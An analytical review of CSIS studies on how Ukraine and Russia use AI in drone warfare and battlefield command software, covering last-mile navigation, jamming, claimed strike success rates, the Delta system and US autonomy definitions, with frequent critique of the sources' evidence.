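# CSIS Research on Ukraine, Russia and AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare

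## Why CSIS studied Ukraine's military AI, and its first findings in 2024

Since 2024 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research institute in Washington, has published a series of studies on how Ukraine and Russia use artificial intelligence in war. The series covers drone software that can recognise a vehicle or steer the last stretch of a flight, and software that headquarters and front-line units use to share information and divide up the work. Its main author is Kateryna Bondar of the institute's Wadhwani AI Center, which in 2024 was called the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies.

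Before joining CSIS, Bondar advised the Ukrainian government on reforms in defence, finance and innovation, according to the institute. Earlier, she worked for the National Reforms Council under the president and managed assistance projects in the Ministry of Defence for PricewaterhouseCoopers. This background probably helps explain how she reached so many officials and commanders. It is also a reason to read her work with some care, since Ukraine's government has an interest in how Washington sees its technology, and the first study ends by listing ways the United States could help.

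The Ukrainian studies rest largely on interviews. The long March 2025 report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, draws on Bondar's dozens of conversations with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The 2024 studies combine similar conversations with government documents and press reports. Much of the official information is secret, so outsiders can check little of what the interviewees said, and the manufacturers were describing products they sell. CSIS states that its general funds paid for the reports and that no sponsor contributed directly. Bondar's side project, *How Ukraine's War is Reshaping C4ISR for the Modern Battlefield* (2025), appeared in a Dutch institute's series that received money from Microsoft, where she once worked.

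### The link between a drone and its operator

The problem behind the research is that drones depend on a radio link to their pilots. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft, watches video from its camera and sends commands back, and both signals have to continue until the drone hits something. Most other unmanned vehicles depend on people in much the same way. *Defining Autonomy*, a June 2026 CSIS brief by Bondar and Matt Mande, calls this dependence the "tether".

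Electronic warfare, the jamming or deceiving of radio and satellite signals, can cut a drone's link to its pilot. A jammer broadcasts a strong signal on the frequencies the drone uses and drowns out the real one. The drone drifts or falls if the pilot's commands stop arriving, and it loses track of its position if it loses the satellite signal. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, complained that Ukrainian jamming also frequently disrupts Ukrainian drones. Hills, buildings and distance can break the link too, so a drone that drops behind a ridge may lose contact with its pilot just as it reaches the target.

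Flying drones this way also takes many people. In the typical mission that CSIS describes, each drone has a pilot, while one person watches the sensor and jamming data, an engineer prepares the explosive and a commander decides whether to strike. Hitting one target with one FPV drone takes three to six people, and Russia's army outnumbers Ukraine's. Software on the drone might help by letting it finish a flight after the link fails. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, reports that some newer Ukrainian drones can do this. Other software might let fewer people coordinate more drones.

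### What counts as autonomous

CSIS follows the American military in defining autonomy as a system's ability to reach a goal with little or no supervision in a complex and unpredictable setting. Bondar found no autonomy of this kind on the Ukrainian battlefield in March 2025, only partial autonomy, in which software performs some tasks, such as recognising a tank, and people perform the rest. Ukraine has no legal definition of autonomy, and its officials and firms often call a drone "autonomous" when they mean only that nobody is aboard.

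A weapon with a human in the loop waits for somebody to approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the weapon does not wait, but somebody supervises it and can intervene. The March 2025 CSIS report is not quite consistent about the first term. It reserves engagement decisions for people, which fits "in the loop", but it also explains "human in the loop" as the operator's power to override the machine, which fits "on the loop". The difference between approving and overriding is large for a weapon that acts in seconds.

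The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. The definition explicitly includes weapons that an operator can override. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

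Whether a weapon is autonomous therefore depends on who picks the target, not on whether the radio link works. If a pilot marks a particular truck, the link fails, and the drone steers itself into that truck, the weapon is semi-autonomous because a person chose the truck. If the crew instead sends a drone to an area to hit any tank of a certain model, the weapon is autonomous, even if the video link works perfectly and somebody is watching. Under the directive, a type of tank is not a "specific target group", so the drone selects the target.

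The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems supervised by an operator are exempt from this approval. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the 2023 text drops the word "human", which stood before "operator" in the 2012 version. This matters less than it might seem, because the glossary defines an operator as a person. A more common misreading is that the directive requires a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, says no such requirement exists. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive.

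### The ecosystem study of November 2024

*Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* (Bondar, 2024) found that AI at the front was largely experimental, despite the talk of an AI war. It mostly supplied people with information, and nobody was running it in a fully autonomous mode.

Private firms and volunteers had built most of the systems Ukraine had. Between 2014, when Russia first occupied Ukrainian territory, and the full invasion of 2022, volunteers from the technology sector gave the army 11 systems for following the battle and managing fire. These systems contained no machine learning, but they digitized army information that was later used to train AI models. With one of them, Kropyva, a soldier enters an enemy position on a tablet, and the system calculates the aim and sends it to the nearest battery. Between 90 and 95 percent of Ukrainian artillery units have adopted it.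 An official system, Dzvin, stalled because of bureaucracy and corruption, and military officials told CSIS that it no longer mattered.

According to Bondar, about two dozen private companies were developing military AI in early 2022, and more than a thousand were in 2024. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the same study's count of 243 AI companies in all of Ukraine. Presumably the thousand includes drone makers and other defence firms with some AI in their products. An increase is believable, but its size depends on which companies are counted.

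The state acted mainly as a buyer and sponsor. The government set aside about $1.4 billion for drones in 2024. By September, Brave1, a government platform for defence start-ups, had awarded 299 grants worth $6.5 million in total, or roughly $22,000 each, which is very little for developing a weapon. The Ministry of Defence set up an accelerator that aimed to cut the time needed to introduce new equipment from more than two years to about 45 days. Ukraine also created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems. CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology* describes the larger shift from entirely state-owned research to innovation left to commercial firms.

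Funding still fell short. Industry sources told Bondar that FPV production in 2024 exceeded two million drones, of which the government had contracted one million. The defence minister later put the year's total at more than 1.5 million FPV drones and about two million drones of all kinds, according to a statement cited in CSIS's March 2025 report. The industry figure may have described capacity more than output, but the discrepancy is a reason to be cautious about producers' own figures in either case.

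Ukraine deliberately left military AI almost unregulated. The Ministry of Digital Transformation, which is responsible for AI policy, announced that it would not propose rules for AI in defence. The Ministry of Defence took part in an international political declaration on responsible military AI, but had published no strategy of its own on AI or autonomous systems.

Bondar sorts the uses of AI into six groups. Autonomy on board unmanned systems had advanced furthest. The other five are analyzing battlefield data for commanders, studying open sources and disinformation, clearing mines, running training simulations and assessing damage.

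Bondar attributes the speed of development first to the threat to Ukraine's existence, which made soldiers and officials willing to try unfinished products. Civil society and private business were already active, and light regulation let them put prototypes into combat. Engineers worked in repair vans and workshops close to the front, where they saw their products fail and could fix them. Ukraine also received tools it lacked from abroad, including Palantir's analytical software and the Starlink satellite internet service. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025), who did their own interviews in Ukraine, also stress the network of soldiers, volunteers, charities and drone schools.

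These explanations are plausible, but the study has no comparison case to separate the effect of one condition from that of another. Russia also fits the argument poorly, because its army has evidently learned quickly without Ukraine's volunteers or Western partners. Defence executives told Bondar that Russian forces had once needed a month or more to adapt to a Ukrainian innovation and now sometimes needed two or three days.

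Bondar writes that Ukraine's military AI effort has no long-term strategy, too little computing power, too few specialists cleared for secret work, and small firms that duplicate one another's efforts. Even so, most of her interviewees expected that within a year or two unmanned systems would need a person only to confirm the strike. Nineteen months later, CSIS reported that a typical FPV drone mission still needed three to six people.

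### Delta, from a volunteers' map to a command system

*Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, which CSIS published in December 2024, is devoted to the analysis of battlefield data. It covers Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software. Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that a volunteer group named Aerorozvidka made to show soldiers in the eastern Donbas region where the enemy was. The developers added applications as units asked for them, and issued more than 30 releases in 2022 alone. The Ministry of Defence took over the system in 2023, and by August 2024 the whole defence sector, including the police and the border guard, had officially adopted it.

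Delta handles a sighting roughly as follows. Before a reconnaissance drone takes off, its crew enters the time, place and purpose of the flight in a shared timetable, Mission Control, so that friendly units do not jam the drone or crowd its frequency. During the flight, several people can watch the video live through a streaming application such as Vezha. An AI program, Avengers, searches video feeds for military equipment, and other algorithms move the busiest feeds to the top of the analysts' list. If an armoured vehicle appears, an analyst identifies and logs it, which adds it to the shared map with a classification, an image and details of the source.

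A nearby drone or artillery unit sees the vehicle on a phone or tablet, if its access rights allow, or gets an automatic alert because it signed up for updates on that area. It can ask whoever reported the vehicle for more information. A commander then decides whether to strike, and observers can log the result on the same map.

People still did much of the work in this sequence. The ministry reported that Avengers detected about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, while military personnel were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects to the map each month. Even if every Avengers detection had become an entry on the map, these would have made up less than a tenth of the total. The Avengers figure also comes without an error rate, and it may count a vehicle several times if several drones film it. Software to manage the whole cycle from first sighting to confirmed destruction was still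 in development.

The American idea in the paper's title is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. "Combined" refers to allies, "joint" to the different armed services, and "all-domain" to land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. CJADC2 aims to let any sensor send data to any suitable weapon, whichever service owns them. An Army drone might find a target, for example, and a closer Navy munition might strike it. The Pentagon has pursued this from the top down, starting with an overall design. CSIS argues that Ukraine got close to the same result by starting with one useful map.

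Delta fits the description well as a shared picture of the war. It serves every branch, from infantry with phones to the high command, and draws on drones, satellites, fixed cameras and scouts. The Ukrainian navy used it to coordinate more than fifty unmanned craft in the air, on land, on the water and underwater during a NATO-led exercise in Portugal in September 2024. Delta has also exchanged data with a Polish artillery system and has been shown to work with Link 16, the NATO data standard that F-16 fighters use.

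Delta fits the concept less well as a system that connects sensors to weapons. Much of the evidence that it works across domains and with allies comes from tests and exercises without serious jamming. Nearly all the artillery relied on Kropyva, which exchanged data with Delta but was not fully integrated with it. Delta keeps its data on servers abroad, safe from Russian missiles, so using it at the front requires an internet connection, usually through Starlink. Its developers were still aiming for 100,000 users, which is a small number for software said to support nearly the entire military, though one screen in a command post can serve many soldiers. When the US Army secretary later told senators that Delta integrates "every single drone, every sensor, and every shooting platform", he claimed far more than CSIS had documented. The paper's statement that Delta "closely resembles" the concept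 is easier to defend than a plain yes to the question in its title.

The lesson about building from the bottom up also needs qualifying, because the paper reports that development went significantly faster under the ministry than under the volunteers alone. Volunteers found the right product, and the state then gave it staff and reach. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds a motive that CSIS does not emphasize, which is that Ukraine wanted such a system under its own sovereign control. However, Carnegie repeats the CSIS wording about the digital map in its account of Delta's origin, so it does not independently confirm that account.

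American planners also have to connect older systems, a task that Ukraine could largely put off. Delta's engineers connected modern drones and cameras first and turned to older weapons later. In March 2026 the Pentagon chose Maven Smart System, a Palantir product, as the basis for CJADC2. Five months later, Real Clear Defense (2026) judged that the Pentagon still had the harder job of connecting the services' existing sensor systems, each with its own data standards and security rules.

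## The March 2025 report: which tasks Ukraine's drones perform without an operator

Delta helps people decide where to send a drone, and CSIS's March 2025 report examines what the drone can then do without them. Ukraine's commanders want to take soldiers out of direct combat and replace them with unmanned systems, mainly because Russia has far more soldiers. No written strategy sets out this aim, but Bondar heard it from both officers and manufacturers, and it already guided what the army bought. The technology was well short of this aim, and in early 2025 people still decided whom to strike.

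An attack near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, shows how wide the gap was. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade assaulted Russian positions with FPV drones and ground robots, some armed with machine guns, and sent no infantry. CSIS calls this the first fully unmanned operation. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* (2024) stated only that Ukraine had "reportedly" made its first such attack. The claim came from the brigade's spokesman, according to The Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones*.

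Officers from the brigade later gave a fuller account in The Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025). About 30 drones attacked, each with its own pilot, and dozens more provided surveillance. Just under 100 soldiers planned, flew and supported the mission. They rehearsed it three times, and the assault took an hour or two. Infantry then took the position.

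The robots spared soldiers the most dangerous part of the attack but did not reduce the number of soldiers needed. The operation used roughly three soldiers per attacking drone, about the same as an ordinary FPV mission. CSIS notes that people steered all the machines by remote control. The brigade lost no drones to Russian jamming, so the Lyptsi attack does not show what happens when the radio link fails.

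### Sorting the intelligence

Bondar examines AI in three areas, starting with intelligence analysis. The Avengers team, whose detection program works with Delta, began in 2022 with video from fixed cameras along main roads, when Russian columns were driving through northern Ukraine. After the Russians withdrew from the north, the cameras had little left to film. The models trained on the roadside footage also worked poorly on drone video, which shows vehicles at many angles and sizes.

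The team responded by putting most of its effort into data. Volunteers and private firms label footage for one large shared dataset, following written rules on such things as resolution and season. A separate collection, used only for testing, might show a particular Russian tank in other colours, hidden in bushes or under an anti-drone net. Because the models were not trained on these images, the test gives a more accurate estimate of how often they raise false alarms.

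The team and outside companies use the shared dataset to train many small models, each for one kind of footage, such as the video from a particular drone. Bondar told Breaking Defense that the Ukrainians had first imagined one huge platform for everything but slowly gave up the idea (*Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*). Small models are cheaper and easier to update, and they can run on the modest computer inside a drone. An approved manufacturer can train its own model on footage that matches its camera and usual altitude. The footage stays on government computers, and only the finished model leaves, in encrypted form. CSIS says the specialised models are also much more accurate than a single general one but gives no test scores to support this.

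AI also sorts sound and text. Zvook, a network of listening stations that cost about $500 each, detects the noise of drones and missiles and usually reports them to Delta within 12 seconds. CSIS gives Zvook's false-positive rate as 1.6 percent. Another system, Griselda, transcribes intercepted Russian conversations and extracts names and places. Griselda's founder estimates that it cuts the human labour involved by 99 percent. The report's list of key findings presents this estimate as fact, without attributing it to him.

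### Recognising a target in flight

Automatic target recognition does similar work on board the drone. The software detects an object of interest in the camera image, classifies it as, say, a vehicle, a person or a building, and then tracks it as it moves. A simple system can track a shape that a pilot has marked without classifying it. But a drone that selects its own targets has to classify them, and mistakes at that step are the most dangerous.

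CSIS reports that recognition range had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat and two kilometres in good conditions. A product from the firm ZIR System distinguishes infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks, and locks on from a kilometre away. These categories are not enough to determine whether a target is lawful, since soldiers also ride in minivans.

Other evidence suggests a shorter range. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, an assessment for the Institute for the Study of War, Stepanenko (2025) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing such drones for almost two years and said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Both accounts may be true, since cameras and models differ between firms, but a kilometre is probably closer to what good equipment achieves than to what most crews had.

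CSIS is also inconsistent about how well the software handles deception. Its key findings say the software counters decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but its chapter on recognition lists inflatable tanks and camouflage among the things that confuse both the algorithms and the operators. The second claim is more plausible, because the same chapter says engineers have to keep retraining their models as the enemy finds new ways to hide.

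### Flying the last stretch

Last-mile navigation was the most useful of these functions to FPV crews. In Ukrainian usage, the term means software that flies the drone through its final approach after the operator has seen and confirmed the target. Bondar watched a demonstration by a company called The Fourth Law, in which the pilot found a moving truck in the video and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and from then on one algorithm followed the truck while another flew the drone. With VGI-9, a widely used system of the same kind, the pilot can make small corrections while the link holds, and the drone continues on its own if the link fails.

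This makes local jamming less effective. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres, and a piloted drone loses its link within that range, just when it most needs steering. A drone that has locked on from 500 metres is already flying itself by then, so the jammer has no commands to block. The same software helps when a drone drops behind a hill or the video arrives late. CSIS reports video delays of two to three seconds on some flights, during which a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres.

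However, the pilot has to find the target before the link is lost. Russia also uses long-range jammers that cover much larger areas. Stepanenko reports that the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained in 2024 that Russian jammers stood along the front line instead of near the targets, so crews struggled to keep contact after launch. VGI-9 partly solves this with a mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed zone, but someone still has to spot the target from the other side.

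The approach is not very precise either. Operators told CSIS that they expect the drone to arrive within a "reasonable" radius. It will probably hit the tank, but not necessarily where the armour is thin, so it may disable the tank without destroying it.

Software flies Ukraine's long-range drones for most of the distance, but people do much of the work before and after. The drones follow a planned route, often with more than 1,000 points, and compare the ground below with stored images when satellite signals fail. On the Lyutyi, which reportedly accounts for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, the final approach was still mainly manual. One operator described getting a 15-to-20-page mission plan that set out the flight minute by minute.

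### How much the success rate rises

In the report's most quoted claim, CSIS says autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, making success "three to four times" more likely. That multiple is at the low end of what Bondar's ranges imply, since going from 20 to 70 percent multiplies the success rate by 3.5 and going from 10 to 80 percent multiplies it by eight.

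But the gain depends heavily on the pilot's skill. CSIS reports that highly skilled pilots hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time without the software, so it raises their hit rate by a factor of only about 1.4 to 2.7. The software helps the weakest pilots most, which fits Bondar's finding that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.

The rates can be used to estimate how many drones and how much money each hit takes. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, and one hit is enough, the expected number of drones per hit is 1/p. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) puts the materials for one FPV sortie at about $500. Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at the state platform Brave1, estimated in a Reuters report carried by the Kyiv Post in July 2024 that a simple targeting system would add about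 $150.

| Who flies the final approach | Success rate | Expected drones per hit | Materials per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pilot | 10–20% | 5–10 | $2,500–5,000 |
| Highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2–3.3 | $1,000–1,670 |
| Software | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 | $810–930 |

On these assumptions, the software pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by more than 30 percent, because a $650 drone costs 1.3 times as much as a $500 one. It does so even when compared with the best pilots, though the saving is then small. CSIS itself argues that the software saves money because one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. That implies a starting hit rate of 11 to 13 percent, which is near the bottom of the range for crews. CSIS also expects savings because autonomous drones can return to base and fly again, but this does not apply to FPV drones that explode on their targets. The Fourth Law was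 still testing autonomous bomb release in a laboratory.

Attempts are also not independent, since a jammer that stops the first drone will probably stop the next one. Suppose half of all targets have jammers, and pilots hit those 5 percent of the time and the others 35 percent of the time. The average rate is 20 percent, so the formula gives five drones per hit. But crews that keep trying until they succeed need about three drones for an unprotected target and 20 for a protected one, or more than 11 on average. This strengthens the case for software that gets past jammers, and it makes an average success rate a poor guide to how many drones a unit should order.

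Bondar writes that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on these rates. Some of the companies make the products in question, and nobody had run a controlled trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software. The rates also predated most of the drones. Makarchuk had already told Reuters that new pilots might hit as little as 10 percent of the time, and had predicted about 80 percent for drones with AI. When Bondar's interviewees agreed eight months later, they may have been partly repeating a forecast well known in the industry. Makarchuk also gave 30 to 50 percent as the rate for most FPV units, not just the highly skilled ones. If he was right, the typical gain is much smaller than CSIS suggests.

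Jamming also makes strikes hard to confirm. An executive at NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian maker of targeting software, told Reuters that his firm could not always confirm strikes visually because of the jamming around valuable targets. He was sure of strikes on three tanks, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*. If a drone loses its link before impact, its crew needs another drone overhead to know whether it hit.

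Jajcay's article allows a rough check of the 70 to 80 percent figure from outside the industry. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served on a Ukrainian FPV team for six months and kept a tally of sorties. In 43 percent of them, the drone hit its intended target and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent, and friendly jamming and interference from other drones accounted for about 6 percent more. If software had saved all of those drones, and they had then done as well as the rest, the success rate would have been 43/63, or about 68 percent. A rate of 70 to 80 percent is therefore conceivable, but only if software eliminates almost every radio failure and some of the pilots' mistakes too. Software cannot fix the roughly 10 percent of sorties in which the drone arrived but the explosive failed.

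The success rate in his tally depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. It falls from 43 percent to between 20 and 30 percent if he includes missions that his team declined because of weather, faults or jamming. Different ways of counting attempts may explain some of the disagreement over how often ordinary pilots succeed.

Few drones had the software. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the nearly two million drones it produced that year. Bondar told Breaking Defense that the true number might be much higher. It probably was, since NORDA Dynamics alone had delivered more than 10,000 copies of its software to drone makers by the autumn, but even several times as many would have been a small share of production. Bondar estimated that the military wanted AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025.

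### Why a person still approved the strike

CSIS mostly attributes the lack of full autonomy to technology that was not ready. Bondar told Nover in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that engineers could already put a recognition model and a navigation model on the same drone, which could then find a target, decide to strike it and attack. According to Bondar, the military did not allow this because the models made too many mistakes. In one case, the software classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian. Nobody died, but the people who saw the error concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine.

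By her account, human approval was more a safety measure than an ethical commitment. No law required it, because Ukraine had left military AI almost unregulated. A rule based on error rates is likely to weaken as errors become rarer, and some manufacturers were already planning for that. The Fourth Law hoped that a pilot would eventually only launch the drone and mark a point on the map. The drone would then fly there, drop its bomb and return in radio silence. ZIR System was working on drones that could search a zone for targets and attack them. Either company's drone would be an autonomous weapon under the American directive if nobody confirmed the particular target.

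### Cables, phone networks and the mid-2025 assessments

In June 2025 Stepanenko concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine had yet used AI drones at scale. Her assessment cites CSIS on this point, so it is not fully independent, but it adds evidence that CSIS lacked about how the products performed. The manufacturer who doubted the cameras also called the technology "raw" and said that drones had trouble following moving targets, whereas CSIS describes VGI-9 as able to hit vehicles moving at 80 kilometres an hour. He found that the final approach normally worked on fixed-wing drones, which fly longer distances, but that small quadcopters had difficulty getting close enough to a target. Russia had similar problems. Footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet loitering munition, a drone that can wait over an area before diving on a target, lock onto an armoured vehicle and then swerve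 into a pile of debris.

Stepanenko found that both armies had turned to a simpler answer to jamming, the fibre-optic drone, which unrolls a thin cable behind it as it flies. Commands and video travel through the cable, so there is no radio signal to jam. At a CSIS event in May, which CSIS published as *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), Bondar said that the main purpose of AI on drones was to overcome jamming, but that "AI is really hard" and a cable was much easier. However, the cable is heavy and can snag on obstacles, and a drone with ten kilometres of it costs about twice as much as a radio-controlled one, according to Jajcay.

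The cable defeats jamming while leaving the pilot in control until impact, so an army that wants autonomy only to get past jammers may not need it. But a cable doesn't let one person handle more drones, which was the other reason for wanting autonomy. Ukraine pursued both cables and autonomy. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre based on 38 interviews, describes FPV drones gaining cables and autonomous final guidance over the same period.

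The other speaker at the May event was Samuel Bendett, a specialist in Russian unmanned systems. He said that Russian drones, too, needed an operator to approve the target, even if some could then fly to it alone. He also cautioned that "swarm" in this war usually meant a group of drones with at least one operator for each drone. Bondar said that Ukraine's start-ups had built their products from freely available software and had reached a "glass ceiling" that they could not break without much more investment in research.

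Four days later, in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* explains that pilots outside Russia controlled the drones through Russian mobile phone networks, while autopilot software kept them stable when commands arrived late. Bondar thinks AI "likely" also helped with aiming. Ukrainian planners had studied museum aircraft to find the weak points of Russian bombers, and the drones struck those points. She acknowledges that nobody has publicly confirmed any autonomous strikes. Yet one of her closing lessons is that AI-enabled targeting lets cheap drones strike "with surgical precision". That goes further than her evidence, since a well-briefed pilot could have aimed at the same places.

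The damage is uncertain too. CSIS repeats the figure of more than 40 aircraft hit, while open-source estimates reported by CEPA, another Washington policy institute, came to at least 22. The operation provides limited evidence about electronic warfare, because the drones took off just outside the airfields, far from the jammers at the front, and the phone networks kept working.

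## The 2026 reports on Russia: command software and drones that may choose targets

In 2026 Bondar turned to Russia, where she could not interview the people who build and use the systems. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, from early that year, covers the software that headquarters and front-line units use. A later report, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar 2026), examines the drones and the industry behind them.

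She used only open sources for both reports: Russian military and policy texts, speeches by leaders, and more than 150 Telegram channels, some of them closed or semi-closed, where engineers and volunteers discuss their work. For the April report she also interviewed Ukrainian soldiers and foreign specialists on the Russian military, but she does not say how many.

Official plans show what the Russian state wants but not whether it works. Military journals are more useful when their writers admit failures, which they have little reason to invent. Telegram shows which tools soldiers use and what goes wrong with them, but developers also promote their products there, and secret programmes may never appear. Ukrainian soldiers can watch how Russian drones behave and take apart the ones that crash, but they can often only infer what the makers programmed the drones to do. This limits what anyone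 can say about the V2U drone.

### Why Russia's single command system stalled

For about twenty years the Russian Ministry of Defence has wanted an automated system that connects every headquarters, sensor and weapon, much like the American CJADC2. It began by writing standards for terms, data and equipment. In 2013 it adopted a Russian operating system, Astra Linux, as the common platform, but the complete system never reached the front.

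CSIS blames organisation more than technology. The state institutes responsible build missiles and jammers well but develop software slowly. Officials survey users' needs before programming starts, mostly with paper questionnaires, and the answers often arrive late or incomplete. Several organisations hold parts of the data, and nobody is clearly responsible for all of it. An earlier system for battlefield units reached production by 2018, but its data links were unreliable and it was vulnerable to jamming.

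Soldiers improvised with civilian software, marking targets in AlpineQuest, a map app for hikers, and streaming drone video over Discord, a chat service for gamers. In early 2025, a doctored copy of AlpineQuest began sending users' locations and files to whoever had planted the spyware. The Russian authorities banned Discord in 2024, but many units kept using it.

Glaz/Groza, a set of programs by an unknown developer, replaced some of this. A drone operator puts a crosshair on an object in the video and marks it. Glaz works out the coordinates and sends them to a teammate's tablet, where Groza calculates how to aim the guns. After the first round lands, the operator marks the impact, and Groza corrects the aim. CSIS says this cuts the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes. None of these steps, as CSIS describes them, needs machine learning, since a person finds the target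 and the software does the calculations, as Kropyva does for Ukrainian gunners.

Svod is the ministry's own project for giving tactical units a shared picture of the battle. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced it in August 2025, with field trials due that autumn. CSIS acknowledges that Svod may be a new design or a reworking of earlier failed projects, but still treats it as evidence of Russia's "capacity to absorb failure and adapt under pressure". CSIS had no trial results, and an announcement alone cannot establish that Russia has this capacity.

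The June 2026 brief from CSIS says Russia has "effectively shelved" the single system, which is probably too strong. The command report cites a 2025 article in the Russian journal *Military Thought* on standards for such systems, and Putin called for AI in automated command systems in April 2025. The effort has moved to smaller tools, but the ministry does not seem to have dropped the larger aim.

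### Drones, commanders and the 80 percent claim

Drones made the smaller tools urgent. Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, deputy head of Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces, said in an interview that drones carry out up to 80 percent of all fire missions and that Russian forces strike about 300 targets a day. CSIS repeats the percentage in its key findings without naming him. Its June brief makes the broader claim that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions for both sides. Ishtuganov has an interest in a high figure because he helps run the drone branch. The figure also doesn't measure drones' share of the damage, because many drones miss and one artillery mission can involve many shells.

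Russian military scholars were less confident. They wrote in early 2025 that their army still had no complete system for managing its drones and was one and a half to two years behind Ukraine, which had Delta.

Russia plans for AI in its command systems to support commanders rather than replace them. The AI would process sensor data and forecast how a battle might develop, including the speed of an advance and the likely losses. It would also suggest courses of action, and the commander would choose among them.

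The technology for this is uneven. On a nine-step readiness scale, Russian specialists rate image and sensor recognition at 6 to 9, from a tested prototype to a product proven in use, and text analysis at 1 to 3, which is early research. The gap in text analysis is serious for headquarters because commanders spend more than 55 percent of their planning time drafting, presenting and approving documents.

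CSIS expects Russia to narrow the gap by adapting language models that anyone can download, such as Mistral, Llama and Qwen. Its evidence comes mainly from the civilian job market, where more than a third of AI vacancies mention systems that let a model search a set of documents before answering. These vacancies indicate what Russian companies build, but CSIS found no certified military tool for text analysis in use and no public evidence of formal partnerships between the large technology firms and the ministry. CSIS nevertheless lists among its key findings that developers already adapt these models for military use.

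The army has much more image data. In 2025 it began collecting drone video along with strike results, and linked each pilot's footage to a personal number. This lets instructors follow a pilot's progress, makes it harder for pilots to fake results, and gives developers material for training AI models. Some of the detail comes from a ministry video of Belousov visiting a command post, and CSIS considers the video probable propaganda.

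### Kronshtadt, the Lancet and Molniya

The principle that commanders make the decisions applies to headquarters software. In the April report, Bondar examines how much the drones themselves can do and finds that the most ambitious company had fielded the least.

That company is Kronshtadt, which makes a large long-range drone called Orion. In 2021 it presented plans for an unmanned combat aircraft, Grom, that would command up to ten smaller drones and reassign their tasks in flight. In 2023 it brought in another manufacturer to develop swarm software, and in 2024 it was still showing a revised airframe. Ukrainian soldiers told CSIS they had seen no such swarms. Ukrainian forces have repeatedly shot down Orions, and specialists who examined the wreckage found no advanced computer of the kind onboard AI usually needs. By August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.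 Bondar reasons that Russia readily tries unfinished weapons in combat, so a working swarm would probably have appeared by now. This inference is sensible, but it assumes that Ukrainians would have noticed a swarm if Russia had used one.

The Lancet, a loitering munition from the company ZALA Aero, is widely used. A reconnaissance drone finds a possible target, people at a ground station select it, and the Lancet receives the coordinates and images. One operator told Russian television that he can switch on an AI feature he called "Ira" for the final approach. Bondar concludes that this is IRRA, the software that ZALA's civilian drones use to inspect energy facilities and spot fires. The similar names make this possible but do not prove it. She then treats IRRA as the software that links all of ZALA's targeting process.

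She is more careful about a Lancet strike on a Ukrainian sea drone, which some reports had cited as a sign of the weapon's growing autonomy. Ukrainian specialists who watched the footage thought the manoeuvres looked like those of a human pilot. On this evidence, people still choose the Lancet's targets and often steer it to them.

Molniya is a much cruder aircraft made of foam and plywood. Volunteers built the first ones in garages, and the state paid for mass production once the design had proved effective. The version Bondar describes has simple last-mile navigation software, which follows a moving shape that stands out from its background but cannot tell a tank from a tractor. The operator still picks the target, so the weapon is semi-autonomous under the American directive.

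The Molniya's advantage is price. The first ones reportedly cost about $300, and a version with better cameras and a satellite link costs about $5,000, while estimates for a Lancet are around $50,000. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. Even if every Molniya had cost $5,000, together they would have cost a little over half as much as the Lancets, for more than five times as many launches. Bondar concludes that cheap, adequate AI beats sophisticated AI. But she gives no hit rates for either drone, and the Lancet may well do more damage per launch.

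### Training and foreign components

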